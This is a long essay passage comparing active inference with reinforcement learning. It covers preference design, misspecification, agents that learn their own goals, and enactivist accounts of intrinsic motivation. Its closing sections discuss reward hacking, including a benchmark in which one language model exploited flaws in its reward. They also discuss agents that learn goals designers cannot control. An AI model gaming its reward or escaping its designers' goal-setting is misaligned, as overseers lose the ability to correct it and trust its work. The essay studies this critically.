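The information gain is how much the agent expects its beliefs about hidden states to change when the observation arrives. At the start of FrozenLake, a plan that goes to square 6 is equally likely to lead to the Frisbee or the hole, so its expected log-preference is $0.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 4 = 0$. If plain ice also has a log-preference of 0, wandering on the ice scores the same. But visiting square 6 reveals where the Frisbee is, an information gain of $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats, and this gain alone makes the agent go there. In later episodes, it knows where the Frisbee is and goes straight to it.

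Champion and colleagues count four such formulas for expected free energy in the literature and find no agreed definition that yields all four without further assumptions. A definition that starts from preferences over observations yields all four only if one assumes that preferred observations arise from preferred states through table A. This assumption rules out some preferences. In the heater example, no mixture of "on" and "off" makes the sensor read "warm" more than 90% of the time, so a preference for "warm" on 95% of readings does not correspond to any preference about the heater. The agent could also satisfy such a preference by interfering with the sensor. A definition that starts from preferences over states is better justified mathematically, but it yields only two of the four formulas.

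### Where the curiosity comes from

Supporters often present curiosity as a consequence of the free energy principle. They usually argue that a system that minimises free energy must expect to keep minimising it. It does not yet have its future observations, so it has to average free energy over the ones it predicts, and the result is supposed to be expected free energy.

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked this argument by carrying variational free energy into the future with as few changes as possible. They call the result the free energy of the future. With $C(o,s)$ for the version of the agent's model that includes its preferences, the two quantities are

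$$\text{free energy of the future} = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln Q(s \mid o) - \ln C(o,s)\right],$$

$$\text{expected free energy} = \mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln Q(s \mid \pi) - \ln C(o,s)\right].$$

Expected free energy differs from the free energy of the future in one term: it uses the agent's belief from before it sees the observation, instead of the belief from after, which ordinary free energy also uses. Expected free energy therefore equals the free energy of the future minus the information gain, and the agent is curious because researchers defined its objective with that subtraction.

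Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. They split it into a preference term and a positive information-gain term, so an agent that minimises the sum would learn as little as it could. The same pressure keeps beliefs close to the prior in ordinary inference. The result depends somewhat on how one splits the formula. If the preferences enter exactly as they do in expected free energy, and inference is exact, the free energy of the future is just $-\mathbb{E}[\ln C(o)]$. Minimising that is ordinary reward maximisation with $\ln C$ as the reward, so the agent is indifferent to information. The FrozenLake agent would then have no reason to leave the ice in its first episode.

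Their proposed replacement minimises the divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it prefers. It becomes ordinary variational free energy once the observation is known, so one objective can serve both perception and planning. *Active inference* objects in a footnote that this replacement makes agents less averse to ambiguity and stops them from seeking information. Both sides are partly right, because the replacement contains an information-gain term but also a term that favours noisy observations. The two terms add up to the total unpredictability of what the agent will see, so a screen of static could attract it as strongly as a map.

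The footnote's justification for expected free energy is that active inference is about curious agents and needs a formula that makes them curious. That is a good reason for an engineer to use it, and reinforcement learning researchers give the same reason for adding an exploration bonus to a reward. The free energy principle requires neither expected free energy nor an exploration bonus, so an agent's curiosity is as much a design decision as its preferences.

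### Turning a reward into preferences

Any reward function over a finite set of states can become a preference distribution. The standard recipe is

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(s))}{\sum_{s'} \exp(\beta R(s'))},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the agent prefers high-reward states.

Suppose there is a good state with reward 1 and a bad state with reward 0. With $\beta = \ln 4$, the exponentials are 4 and 1, so the preferences are 0.8 and 0.2. Now compare a plan that reaches the good state for certain with one that reaches it 80% of the time. The agent observes the state directly and has nothing to learn, so risk is the whole score:

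| Plan | Risk when $\beta = \ln 4$ | Risk when $\beta = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Good state for certain | 0.223 | 0.018 |
| Good state 80% of the time | 0 | 0.318 |

With the lower $\beta$, the agent chooses the plan that fails a fifth of the time, because that plan reproduces the preference distribution exactly. A reward maximiser would always choose the plan that is certain to succeed. With $\beta = 4$, the preferences are about 0.98 and 0.02, and the agent chooses that plan too.

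Writing out the risk explains the reversal:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q\,\|\,C_\beta\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[R] - \mathrm{H}[Q] + \text{constant}.$$

The agent maximises expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictability, $\mathrm{H}[Q]$, and $\beta$ sets their relative weight. The ranking of these two plans changes at a $\beta$ of about 2.5.

Whether this behaviour is desirable depends on the task. Body temperature ought to vary a little, so an agent that reproduces a healthy spread is behaving correctly. But a designer who gives "the patient receives the right drug" a preference of 0.8 probably means that it matters a lot, while the agent would treat giving the wrong drug one time in five as perfect performance.

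The recipe also requires the designer to choose $\beta$ well. Doubling every reward leaves a reward maximiser's best policy unchanged, but for an active inference agent it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which can change the plan it chooses, as the table shows. Errors in the reward also carry over to the preferences. If the reward overvalues an outcome by $\delta$, the recipe multiplies that outcome's odds in the preference distribution by $e^{\beta\delta}$. With $\beta = 4$, an error of 0.5 makes the outcome about seven times as probable as it should be, relative to correctly valued outcomes.

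### When the two methods choose the same actions

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out when an active inference agent behaves exactly like an ideal reward maximiser. Their standard is Bellman optimality, which requires choices that give the highest expected total reward from every state and at every time. They assume a finite set of states and actions, a limited number of steps and an agent that already knows the transition probabilities. They also let $\beta$ grow without limit (the zero-temperature limit), so that the preference distribution puts all its probability on the states with the highest reward.

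In this limit, any action sequence that minimises expected free energy also maximises expected reward among the available sequences. When several sequences tie for the highest expected reward and the agent can observe the state directly, it picks one that leaves its future states as unpredictable as possible. Da Costa and colleagues describe this as keeping options open.

But picking the best fixed sequence of actions is not always the best way to behave. They prove that the standard active inference agent is Bellman optimal when it plans one step ahead, but that this guarantee does not extend to longer horizons. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors. The left door leads at random to a red room or a blue room, each with two buttons. Pressing the correct button earns a reward of 1, but the correct button is different in the two rooms. Behind the right door, either button earns 0.6.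 Any fixed plan that starts with the left door presses the correct button half the time, so it is worth 0.5, and the standard agent chooses the right door. A better planner would account for seeing the room's colour before choosing a button, which makes the left door worth 1.

A newer version, called sophisticated inference, does plan like this. It works backwards from the last step and assumes at each point that the agent will choose the best action for the state it is in. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in the same limit, this version coincides with backward induction and is Bellman optimal over any finite number of steps. The results extend to agents that cannot observe the state directly, if their inferences about it are exact. Practical versions use approximations, so their performance depends on how accurate those are.

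These theorems show that active inference can do what reward maximisation does. This counts against the claim that active inference avoids specification errors, because in the zero-temperature limit the agent pursues whatever states the reward ranks highest, including any that the designer ranked highest by mistake.

Away from the limit, active inference still closely resembles some reinforcement learning methods. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives the agent a bonus for keeping its choice of actions random. *Decision, Inference, and Information* shows that active inference recovers this method's best policy if the agent starts with no bias towards any action. Da Costa and colleagues loosely describe the remaining difference as ambiguity, since maximum-entropy methods minimise only the risk part of the score. *Active inference* mentions a reinforcement learning algorithm that trains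 an agent to match a target distribution over states, so matching a distribution instead of maximising a total is an option in both traditions.

### A comparison on the frozen lake

*Active inference* also tests the two approaches against each other. The researchers ran each agent for 500 episodes, repeated this 200 times, and gave a score of 100 for reaching the Frisbee. The Frisbee stayed on square 6 in one condition and swapped places with the hole five times in the other. The Q-learning agent kept a running estimate of how good each action was on each square, and acted at random 10% of the time. The Bayesian reinforcement learning agent had a model of the lake and tracked its uncertainty about where the reward was.

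| Agent | Average score, Frisbee stays put | Average score, Frisbee moves |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

When the Frisbee first moved, the reinforcement learning agents did badly for about 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovered after one. This advantage came from the agent's model. The researchers had built the Frisbee's two possible positions into the model's hidden states, so the agent could infer where the Frisbee was from one fall into the hole. The reinforcement learning agents had to unlearn what they had learned. *Active inference* acknowledges that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with extra design work might do as well.

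A second experiment is more relevant to misspecification, though the researchers did not design it for that purpose. They varied the rewards for the Frisbee, the hole and plain ice, and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. These are the average scores for four of the six settings, over 100 agents and 100 episodes:

| Frisbee | Hole | Ice | Q-learning | Bayesian reinforcement learning | Active inference |
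|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 95.3 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| 0 | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 39.9 | 44.0 |

In the third row, the designer penalised the hole but left out the Frisbee. All three agents circle on the ice until their 15 moves run out. The two agents with models avoid squares 6 and 8, because either might contain the hole. The researchers attribute this avoidance to how the models represent uncertainty about the two squares, and think a different model might behave differently. Still, leaving out the Frisbee ruined the preference distribution in the same way it would ruin a reward function.

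The active inference agent does differ from Q-learning in the last row, where there is no reward. Q-learning has nothing to learn from and settles into a loop, while the active inference agent keeps exploring and often finds the Frisbee by chance. But the Bayesian reinforcement learning agent does this too, which suggests that the difference comes from representing uncertainty about the world explicitly.

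### Four ways to write down one goal

If preferences can go wrong as rewards do, it matters how designers choose them. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, say there is hardly any research on this question. They tested four ways of specifying the same goal, getting from the top left corner of an empty 3 × 3 grid to the bottom right.

A hard preference puts nearly all the probability on one square, while a soft preference spreads it over several, with more on squares nearer the goal. Either kind can stay fixed, so that the agent prefers the final square at every step. It can also change from step to step to mark out a path, which Torresan and colleagues call goal shaping. These choices give four types of agent, and they trained 10 of each type for 200 episodes. Each agent could see which square it was on but had to learn what its actions did.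 It considered all 256 plans of four moves, of which only six reach the goal.

Agents with hard preferences and goal shaping did best, and all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. With soft preferences and goal shaping, agents took longer to learn and some still failed occasionally. Without goal shaping, performance improved at first, dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, with at least 60% of agents succeeding in most episodes. Agents with soft preferences did slightly better here, spending 15% of all time steps on the goal square, compared with 14.2% for those with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20%, because the goal is four moves away and each episode has five steps.

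The agents without goal shaping learned more about the grid. They found all six routes, while the shaped agents settled on one. Torresan and colleagues suggest that knowing more routes could make the agents more robust if one were blocked, but they did not test this.

Performance dropped because, after some training, the agents without goal shaping gave certain failing plans a lower risk than plans that reached the goal. They had rarely tried these failing plans, so their predictions of where the plans led were spread over many squares. A spread-out prediction diverges less from a sharp preference than a sharp prediction that peaks on a different square does, so a plan gets a lower risk when the agent doesn't know where it leads than when the agent knows it leads to the wrong square.

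The effect is easy to reproduce with made-up numbers. Let the preference be 0.92 for the preferred square and 0.01 for each of the other eight. Standing on a wrong square for certain has a risk of 4.61, and having no idea which square one will be on has a risk of 1.91. The agent adds these up over four steps:

| Plan | Total risk, one fixed goal | Total risk, a goal for every step |
|---|---|---|
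| The agent knows it follows the route to the goal | 13.90 | 0.33 |
| The agent has no idea where it leads | 7.62 | 7.62 |

With one fixed goal, the agent ranks the successful plan below the unknown plan, because the successful plan passes through three squares that the agent knows to be wrong. Combining hard preferences with a goal for every step avoids this problem, since each square along the way is then the preferred one at that moment.

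The bonus for unpredictability causes the wrong choice. Without it, the totals for the fixed goal would be 13.90 for the successful plan and 16.41 for the unknown one, and the agent would choose correctly. The same bonus made the agent in the two-state example prefer the plan that fails a fifth of the time.

Other parts of the agent limited the damage. Plans with unclear results also explain past observations poorly, which raises $F(\pi)$ and makes the agent less likely to choose them. The agents also added up probabilities over all plans before choosing an action, so one overrated plan rarely determined the action. An agent that tries an unfamiliar plan learns where it leads, and the plan then becomes less attractive. Torresan and colleagues therefore treat the effect as an extra, hidden drive to explore. In an empty grid, exploring wastes at most one episode. It would be more harmful in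 a robot that handles chemicals, where untried plans are often the ones to avoid. The experiment is tiny, but the arithmetic behind the effect does not depend on the size of the grid.

Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying preferences "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". Hard and soft preferences correspond to sparse and dense rewards in reinforcement learning, and goal shaping corresponds to reward shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to guide learning. They also note that when researchers scale active inference up to standard reinforcement learning tasks, the agent commonly receives the task's reward as one of its observations, and the designer gives it a preference for high values of that reward. The agent therefore still uses the original reward function, including any mistakes in it.

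### The case for doing without reward

Friston has long argued that a theory of behaviour does not need reward. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, used the mountain-car problem, in which a car too weak to drive straight up a hill must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. Their agent minimised free energy and learned behaviour like that of agents trained by reinforcement learning. They say they did this without "the notion of reward, value or utility". Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, conclude that an optimal policy corresponds to a prior belief about the path the world's hidden states will take. *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?* (2012) shows how prior beliefs can replace cost functions in decision problems more generally.

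One argument for replacing reward with preferences is that reward explains very little. *Active inference* gives the example of someone who goes to a café for coffee. Saying that the coffee is rewarding adds nothing if "rewarding" just means that people go and get it. Another argument is that preferences belong to the agent and can vary with it. The same outcome can be good for one creature and bad for another, or good for the same creature only when it is hungry.

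The argument about explanation applies equally to preferences. Saying that someone goes to the café because they expect to be the kind of person who drinks coffee there is no more informative than citing a reward. The argument about location is better, and gives biologists a good reason to speak of preferences. But moving the numbers from the environment into the agent does not change who chose them. The mountain car also needs an expectation of being at the top of the hill, and the laws of motion do not supply one. In a paper with Da Costa and colleagues, Friston himself accepts that one can read the logarithm of a prior as a reward function, and vice versa. *Active inference*, which he also co-wrote, calls the distinction "in one sense" a false one.

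Active inference agents still differ from reward maximisers in some ways. A pure reward maximiser has no reason to do anything without a reward, but when the researchers removed all preferences from the FrozenLake agent and let it learn table A, it covered the squares it had not yet visited without retracing its steps, and kept trying new routes in later episodes. An active inference agent also always has a model of its world and explicit uncertainty about it, while many reinforcement learning agents have neither. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) reports that active inference often performs about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard tests, but that most practical agents still depend on a learned model and often on explicit planning. These are differences in what each method includes by default, since reinforcement learning researchers can also build agents with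 models, uncertainty and curiosity, and many do.

The most useful difference for misspecification may be that the preferences are in a separate table. Da Costa and colleagues list this transparency as an advantage of the method. An engineer who finds that the FrozenLake agent avoids the Frisbee can look at table C, see that the Frisbee has no entry and add one, without retraining the agent's model of the ice. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coins had no such table, and its designers had to infer its goal from its behaviour. The advantage is greatest when a person has named the states. If a neural network has learned the states from camera images, an entry in table C refers to a pattern of numbers, and the engineer first has to find out what the pattern represents.

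## Are the goals of a self-maintaining agent its own?

An active inference agent stores its preferences in its own memory, and supporters of the method often call those preferences intrinsic. The word has three meanings in this debate, and a goal can be intrinsic in one sense but not in the other two.

A goal is *reward-free* if it does not reach the agent through an external reward signal. It is *undesigned* if no designer chose its content. It is *vital* if a system that keeps failing at it stops existing as that system.

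Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, uses "intrinsic" in roughly the reward-free sense. He defines intrinsic motivation as coming from features of the agent's own architecture, whereas reinforcement learning relies on learned links between actions and reward. He counts an active inference agent's preference distribution as a kind of intrinsic motivation because it is part of the agent from the start, but he adds that in working models it acts much like an ad hoc reward function.

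### Four systems and three tests

A thermostat set to 20 °C pursues a goal without receiving any reward. It compares a temperature reading with its target and switches the heating on or off. But a householder chose that target, and the thermostat doesn't need to reach it to continue existing as a thermostat, even if the house is freezing.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar passes all three tests. It gets no reward signal from outside, and nobody chose sugar as its goal. Natural selection favoured bacteria that found food, but natural selection has no intentions that a bacterium could misread. A bacterium that keeps failing to feed runs out of energy, and its membrane and chemistry break down.

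Torresan and colleagues trained grid-world agents whose goal was to reach the bottom right square. The agents observed only which square they were on, so the goal was reward-free. But the researchers chose that square, and if an agent never reached it, the agent came to no harm and the next episode began.

Suppose an engineer builds a robot that returns to its charger whenever its battery falls below 30%. The goal is reward-free, and the engineer chose it. It is less clear whether the goal is vital. A robot with a flat battery stops working, but its parts stay in place and it resumes when somebody charges it, whereas sugar cannot revive a bacterium that has starved and broken down. The robot also shows that a need is different from a goal, because it would still need electricity if its software ignored the battery.

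| System and goal | Reward-free? | Undesigned? | Vital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat: keep the room at 20 °C | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium: find food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grid-world agent: reach the bottom right square | Yes | No | No |
| Robot: keep the battery charged | Yes | No | Partly, since it stops without charge but does not fall apart |

We can easily make a goal look vital by how we describe the system that has it. By definition, a system that permanently leaves its characteristic states is no longer the same kind of system. If we define the system as "a house at 20 °C", a broken thermostat destroys it, even if the house is undamaged. Testing whether a system would stop existing if it failed at its goal is therefore informative only if we also check whether its parts would break down.

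Reward misspecification is a fault in a goal's content, so a goal can have the same fault even if it involves no reward. The miswired controller that held a nursery at 50 °C received no reward, but its goal was still wrong. A goal that nobody designed cannot be misspecified, but it may not be useful.

### Agents that learn their own preferences

Researchers can try to take the designer's choice out of the preference table by letting the agent fill it in. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*, built such an agent with a mechanism they call Pepper. The agent first learns a model of its world, which the researchers then freeze. It begins with no preferences, in the sense that every category of state or outcome has the same count, $d_i = 1$. During an episode it chooses plans by expected free energy. When the episode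 ends, it updates the counts:

$$d_i \leftarrow d_i + \alpha n_i, \qquad C_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_k d_k}.$$

Here $n_i$ is how often category $i$ came up in the episode, $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $C_i$ is the agent's average preference for that category. The agent samples its working preferences from a distribution around these averages. The new preferences guide the next episode.

For instance, suppose $\alpha = 1$ and the agent has seen a grey wall 20 times, red floor three times and green floor twice. The counts become 21, 4 and 3, so its preferences are now 0.75 for walls, 0.14 for red floor and 0.11 for green. In the next episode it looks for walls, sees more of them, and comes to prefer them more strongly. The rule turns the states an agent usually occupies into the states it aims for. The free energy principle leaves open this step from description to prescription.

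Sajid and colleagues tested the mechanism on a 16 × 16 version of FrozenLake with the rewards removed. They changed the map at different rates and measured how much an agent's path varied between episodes. When the map never changed, agents that learned preferences over states stayed in a small part of the lake. They explored most when the map changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, their paths became repetitive again, and they headed straight for one of two preferred locations regardless of the map. Agents that learned preferences over outcomes tended to favour neutral tiles, because these covered most of the map.

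The second test used a small three-dimensional room with red and green floor tiles and grey walls. The agents developed a strong preference for looking at the walls. An agent that started right next to a wall already satisfied this preference, so it did not move. Sajid and colleagues attribute this to how quickly the agents accumulated experience of walls, how few different situations the room contained, and a world model good enough to predict what the agent would see.

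Nobody chose grey walls as the goal, so these preferences are less designed than those in a handwritten table. But the researchers chose the room, the categories the agent could count, the equal starting counts, the learning rate, the world model's architecture and the planning rule. A designer could change the preference by repainting the walls, which is an indirect way to specify a goal, and its results are harder to predict than those of writing one down. The preference is also not a self-maintenance goal, because watching a wall does nothing to keep the agent running.

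The main result for AI safety is that designers lose control over the agent's goals. An agent without a reward function avoids reward misspecification only because its designer specifies no reward, and Sajid and colleagues say that this removes "the only clear communication channel" through which a designer can set goals. They advise against using Pepper where people need to control the agent's behaviour, as in autonomous vehicles, unless someone first establishes precise preferences under supervision. They also compare the preferences an agent may acquire to kleptomania, a habit at odds with the person's objective interests.

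### Norms from self-production

Enactivism, a school of thought in cognitive science, holds that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) applies this view to the question of how to build artificial agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals.

Enactivism's central idea comes from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who coined the word autopoiesis, meaning self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keep one another going and also produce the system's physical boundary. Enactivists generalise this with two conditions. A network has *operational closure* if each process helps sustain at least one other and depends on at least one other. It is *precarious* if the processes would run down without that support.

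A single cell meets both conditions, as van Es and Kirchhoff (2021) show with a simplified example in *Between pebbles and organisms*. The cell's metabolism builds the membrane and makes enzymes, which it needs to make more enzymes. The membrane keeps the chemistry together and lets the cell control what passes in and out. That exchange brings in the nutrients that sustain the metabolism and the membrane. If the metabolism, the membrane or the exchange failed, the other two would soon fail too.

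Enactivists derive norms from this arrangement. Sugar is good for the bacterium because it feeds the processes that make it up, and a toxic acid is bad because it disrupts them, so no observer has to assign those values. The bacterium also needs what enactivists call adaptivity, the capacity to change its behavior while it is still viable but moving toward conditions that would kill it. It does this when it tumbles away from the acid and swims in a new direction.

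This account explains well how something can matter to a bacterium without anyone having said that it should. Its norms concern what keeps the bacterium alive, so they don't imply that anyone else should welcome the bacterium's success. A pathogen in a wound meets the account's conditions as fully as a useful gut microbe does.

Building a robot that manufactures its own parts has proved difficult, so some enactivists propose giving robots the means to acquire habits instead. Kiverstein and colleagues take up this idea, which Ezequiel Di Paolo suggested in 2003. A habit can sustain itself much as a metabolism does, because the neural, muscular and environmental processes behind it stay organised only if the behaviour keeps recurring. Situations would then be good or bad for the robot depending on whether they helped it maintain its habits.

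Kiverstein and colleagues give smoking as an example of a self-sustaining habit that may harm the organism. A robot's habits would be its own in the same sense, and they might be just as bad for the robot or its owner. If a household robot settled into circling the kitchen table, on this theory it would have a stake in circling but not in cleaning.

### The stone objection

The free energy principle and enactivism both begin with things that persist, which is why the principle looks like the natural mathematics for enactivism. But stones also persist and have characteristic states. A stone stays solid, roughly keeps its shape, and warms and cools within a limited range.

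Van Es and Kirchhoff consider a pebble in a river. A theorist can treat its surface molecules as sensory states, because pressure and temperature act on them. The molecules next to the surface can serve as active states, through which the pebble releases heat and affects the water. The remaining molecules are internal states. The sensory and active states form a Markov blanket, so the pebble qualifies as a system that minimises free energy, and the theorist can describe it as if it were inferring the state of the river.

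Friston and Klaas Stephan anticipated the objection in 2007. They answered that a plant is far from equilibrium and exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings, while a stone is largely at equilibrium. This distinction excludes the stone, but it includes oscillating chemical mixtures and the convection cells in a pan of heated oil, which also hold a steady state away from equilibrium. Few people would say that these systems have goals.

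Friston later proposed a measure called information length, which is larger for systems whose internal states vary more. Van Es and Kirchhoff object that the measure gives only a difference of degree. A shingle beach, with thousands of pebbles that shift and warm differently, could score as highly as a bacterium.

Operational closure separates the two cases better. Flowing water moves a pebble downstream, and both the flow and the movement wear down its surface as it strikes other hard stones. The wear does not sustain the flow, the movement or the presence of other stones, so the processes do not form a loop. No process in the pebble depends on the pebble keeping itself intact, so the enactivist has no reason to say that anything is good or bad for it.

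In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) call an organism's generative model an interpretation of its steady-state density. On that descriptive reading, an organism "prefers" whatever states it is usually in. But a person with a chronic illness may be in pain most days, so pain is one of their characteristic states even though they don't want it. We therefore can't infer an organism's goals from its characteristic states, but this objection doesn't refute the enactivist account.

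### Can the free energy principle describe self-production?

Van Es and Kirchhoff try to add closure to the mathematics. They give each process in a cell its own Markov blanket, with a larger blanket around the whole network. One process sustains another if its active states keep the other's sensory states within their probable range.

The translation is only partly successful. The mathematics of coupled systems describes mutual influence, but one process can sustain another without getting anything back directly. Coupled systems can also disrupt each other, so coupling alone isn't support. Precariousness is also difficult to model. If one process stops, the processes that depend on it receive very improbable inputs, which in this model means that they are likely to fail too, and the failure spreads around the loop. But real organisms often survive the loss of a process because another can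 take over. Van Es and Kirchhoff conclude that the free energy principle can reproduce a limited version of autonomy, the enactivist term for precarious closure.

Kiverstein and colleagues are more hopeful. They distinguish "mere" active inference from "adaptive" active inference. An example of the mere kind is two pendulums that hang from the same beam and synchronise. Each one's motion carries information about the other's, so a theorist can describe them as inferring each other's states, but they can't do anything to change their situation. An adaptive system selects actions by their expected free energy. The main example is a 2020 simulation by Tschantz and colleagues of a bacterium that can either run forwards or tumble into a new direction. The simulated bacterium tumbled when it expected to gain little by running, learned what tumbling did, and went back to running once it had little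 more to learn. Kiverstein and colleagues interpret the rise and fall of its free energy as feedback on how well it is doing.

This distinction excludes pendulums but includes the grid-world agents that Torresan and colleagues trained. Those agents also choose plans by expected free energy, but the researchers wrote the agents' preferences. The distinction only separates agents that plan from things that don't, so it can't be used to determine whose goals an agent is planning for.

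Di Paolo, Evan Thompson and Randall Beer argue that enactivism and the free energy principle are incompatible. As Kiverstein and colleagues report it, the argument is that a system with a fixed steady state keeps returning to the same states and retains no trace of its past. Living things, however, change which states are possible for them, as when an embryo develops or a person learns a skill, and an adaptive act is itself such a change. For example, a caterpillar whose goal was to stay in the states characteristic of caterpillars would have to resist its own metamorphosis.

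Kiverstein and colleagues reply that an agent that balances exploration against pursuing its preferences never settles into one pattern, and that its next action depends on what it has learned. They add that the steady state and the Markov blanket are idealisations, which a real system can violate for a time while the model remains accurate on average. They give the same reply to Aguilera and colleagues, who object that the mathematics requires agent and environment to influence each other symmetrically. But they acknowledge that, as far as they know, nobody has yet built the formal models that would show the principle working in such a system.

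The reply is reasonable for scientists who want an approximate description, but less helpful for anyone who wants to derive an agent's goals from the principle. If an organism's norms form during the changes that the idealisation leaves out, a model of its average behaviour will not capture them.

Kiverstein and colleagues also concede that a simulated agent might model autonomy without being autonomous, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent. The simulated bacterium has no body and exchanges no matter or energy with its surroundings. Its sugar is only a number, and it does not starve after a run of bad luck. One of the three, Tom Froese, had argued in 2019, together with Shigeru Taguchi, that an organism exists because of what it does, whereas a simulated agent exists because a computer is running it.

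### Kiefer's argument for mortal computation

Kiefer turns that doubt about simulations into a detailed argument. His starting point is that motivation is constrained entropy maximisation. Entropy, $\mathrm{H}$, measures how widely a probability distribution spreads over the possibilities. Variational free energy contains it, because the formula for free energy splits into two parts:

$$F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[-\ln p(\eta, b)]}_{\text{energy}} - \underbrace{\mathrm{H}[q]}_{\text{entropy}}.$$

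Minimising $F$ therefore spreads the belief $q$ as widely as the energy term allows, and that term comes from the generative model.

Kiefer finds the same pattern in two other theories of intrinsic motivation. One is empowerment, which measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe:

$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} \left[\mathrm{H}(O) - \mathrm{H}(O \mid A)\right].$$

An empowered agent can reliably produce any of many different observations $O$ through its actions $A$. In the middle of an empty grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so one-step empowerment is $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are only three possible results and empowerment falls to $\ln 3$, or 1.10 nats.

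The other theory is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent tries to have as varied a future as possible. The agent has no stated preferences, yet in experiments it avoids dying, because a dead agent has no more actions to vary. Kiefer objects that this result depends on the experimenters representing death as a state with zero entropy, in which nothing further happens. Physically, a dead body decays into its surroundings, which raises entropy, so an agent that only wanted variety should find death attractive. He concludes that the agent's apparent will to live comes from a distinction between agent and environment that is already part of the model. When the agent is a program, a person defines that distinction.

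Kiefer accepts that constrained entropy maximisation describes every physical system, including a computer running a simulation. His next premise is that in living things the entropy is physical and drives action. He compares life to a campfire. The builder arranges the wood and lets in air, but the movement comes from the fire. Genes, memories and beliefs are like the arrangement of the wood. They encode information and shape the activity, but he thinks these constraints cannot amount to desire on their own.

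Kiefer argues that a digital computer, by contrast, suppresses physical variability. Its circuits force fluctuating voltages into exact 0s and 1s, and a large enough fluctuation makes the program fail. Even the "random" numbers in a simulation usually come from a deterministic formula. He compares such a machine to a sign made of flaming letters, whose message depends on the shape of the letters and would be the same with any other source of light. A digital simulation of free energy minimisation therefore has the right equations, but in his view nothing in it is motivated.

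Genuine motivation would require *mortal computation*, in which the software cannot be separated from the hardware and dies with it. An engineer can copy an ordinary program to a new machine and keep running it. In a mortal computer, physical fluctuations would represent the agent's uncertainty, so a change in the material would be a change in belief. On a strong version of this view, the free energy of physics and variational free energy are the same quantity in different units. Digital systems become powerful partly because they can share knowledge easily and without loss. An agent tied to one body could not do this, a limit Kiefer welcomes.

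The argument is weakest where it moves from physical noise to desire. Kiefer says that replacing a random number formula with a physical source of randomness would be a first step towards mortal computation, but that in living things the variability runs through the whole system. That is a real difference between brains and computers, but it doesn't follow that this difference makes an organism care about anything. Enactivists instead attribute caring to an organism's need to keep producing itself.

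### Does a lack of motivation lead to reward hacking?

Kiefer ends his argument by predicting that simulated agents will tend to hack their rewards. He argues that a pure reinforcement learning agent has no reason to do anything except raise the value its reward function encodes, in any way it can find. More capable agents will find more ways. Living agents also have a drive towards variety, which lets them move beyond any fixed goal and, he claims, generally prevents short-sighted reward hacking.

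Humans complicate this claim. They have motivation of their own if anything does, yet some take drugs or become addicted to electrical stimulation of the brain's pleasure centres. Kiefer discusses both and grants that infants are masters at manipulating their parents. He answers that addiction is a pathology in humans, who can have other reasons to act, while a pure reward maximiser has none. His claim is then a matter of degree, since having its own motivation may give an agent a reason not to hack its reward but does not guarantee that it will resist.

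In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero exploited flaws and Claude Opus 4.5 did not. Both are digital programs, which on Kiefer's account have no motivation of their own. Since both models lack it, its absence cannot explain why only one hacked. Differences in training are a more likely explanation.

Suppose two robots have the same body and choose each action with the same probabilities in every situation, but one uses a random number formula and the other uses thermal noise in a mortal computer. They will switch off their cameras equally often. Perhaps only the second robot wants anything, but reward hacking is a kind of behaviour, so mortal computation could reduce it only by changing what the robot does. Kiefer does not show that the change would be in the right direction. A drive towards variety could even increase reward hacking, since an agent that tries more things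 is more likely to find a flaw in its reward.

Kiefer mentions software changes that might reduce reward hacking. He suggests that homeostatic objectives, which keep variables near target values, are more stable than a reward without an upper limit. He also thinks an objective spread over many local computations should be at least marginally harder to hack than a single number. He treats these ideas as a digression because they leave the agent without real motivation. They are the more useful part of the paper for engineers who want less hacking, who can try them on an ordinary computer.

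He also argues that a simulated agent has no motive to rewrite the program that interprets its cost function, because the cost function does not refer to that program. Living things regularly change their own control systems, for example by forming new habits or shifting their homeostatic set points, and he regards this openness to change as part of what makes their motivation genuine. His account implies that an agent with the same openness would be less likely to keep the goals its designers gave it, including the good ones.

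A narrower version of the prediction still holds. If an agent's only aim is a high reward reading, its objective gives it no reason to avoid raising the reading by unintended means. This follows from the form of the objective, so it would be equally true of a pure reward maximiser made of living cells.

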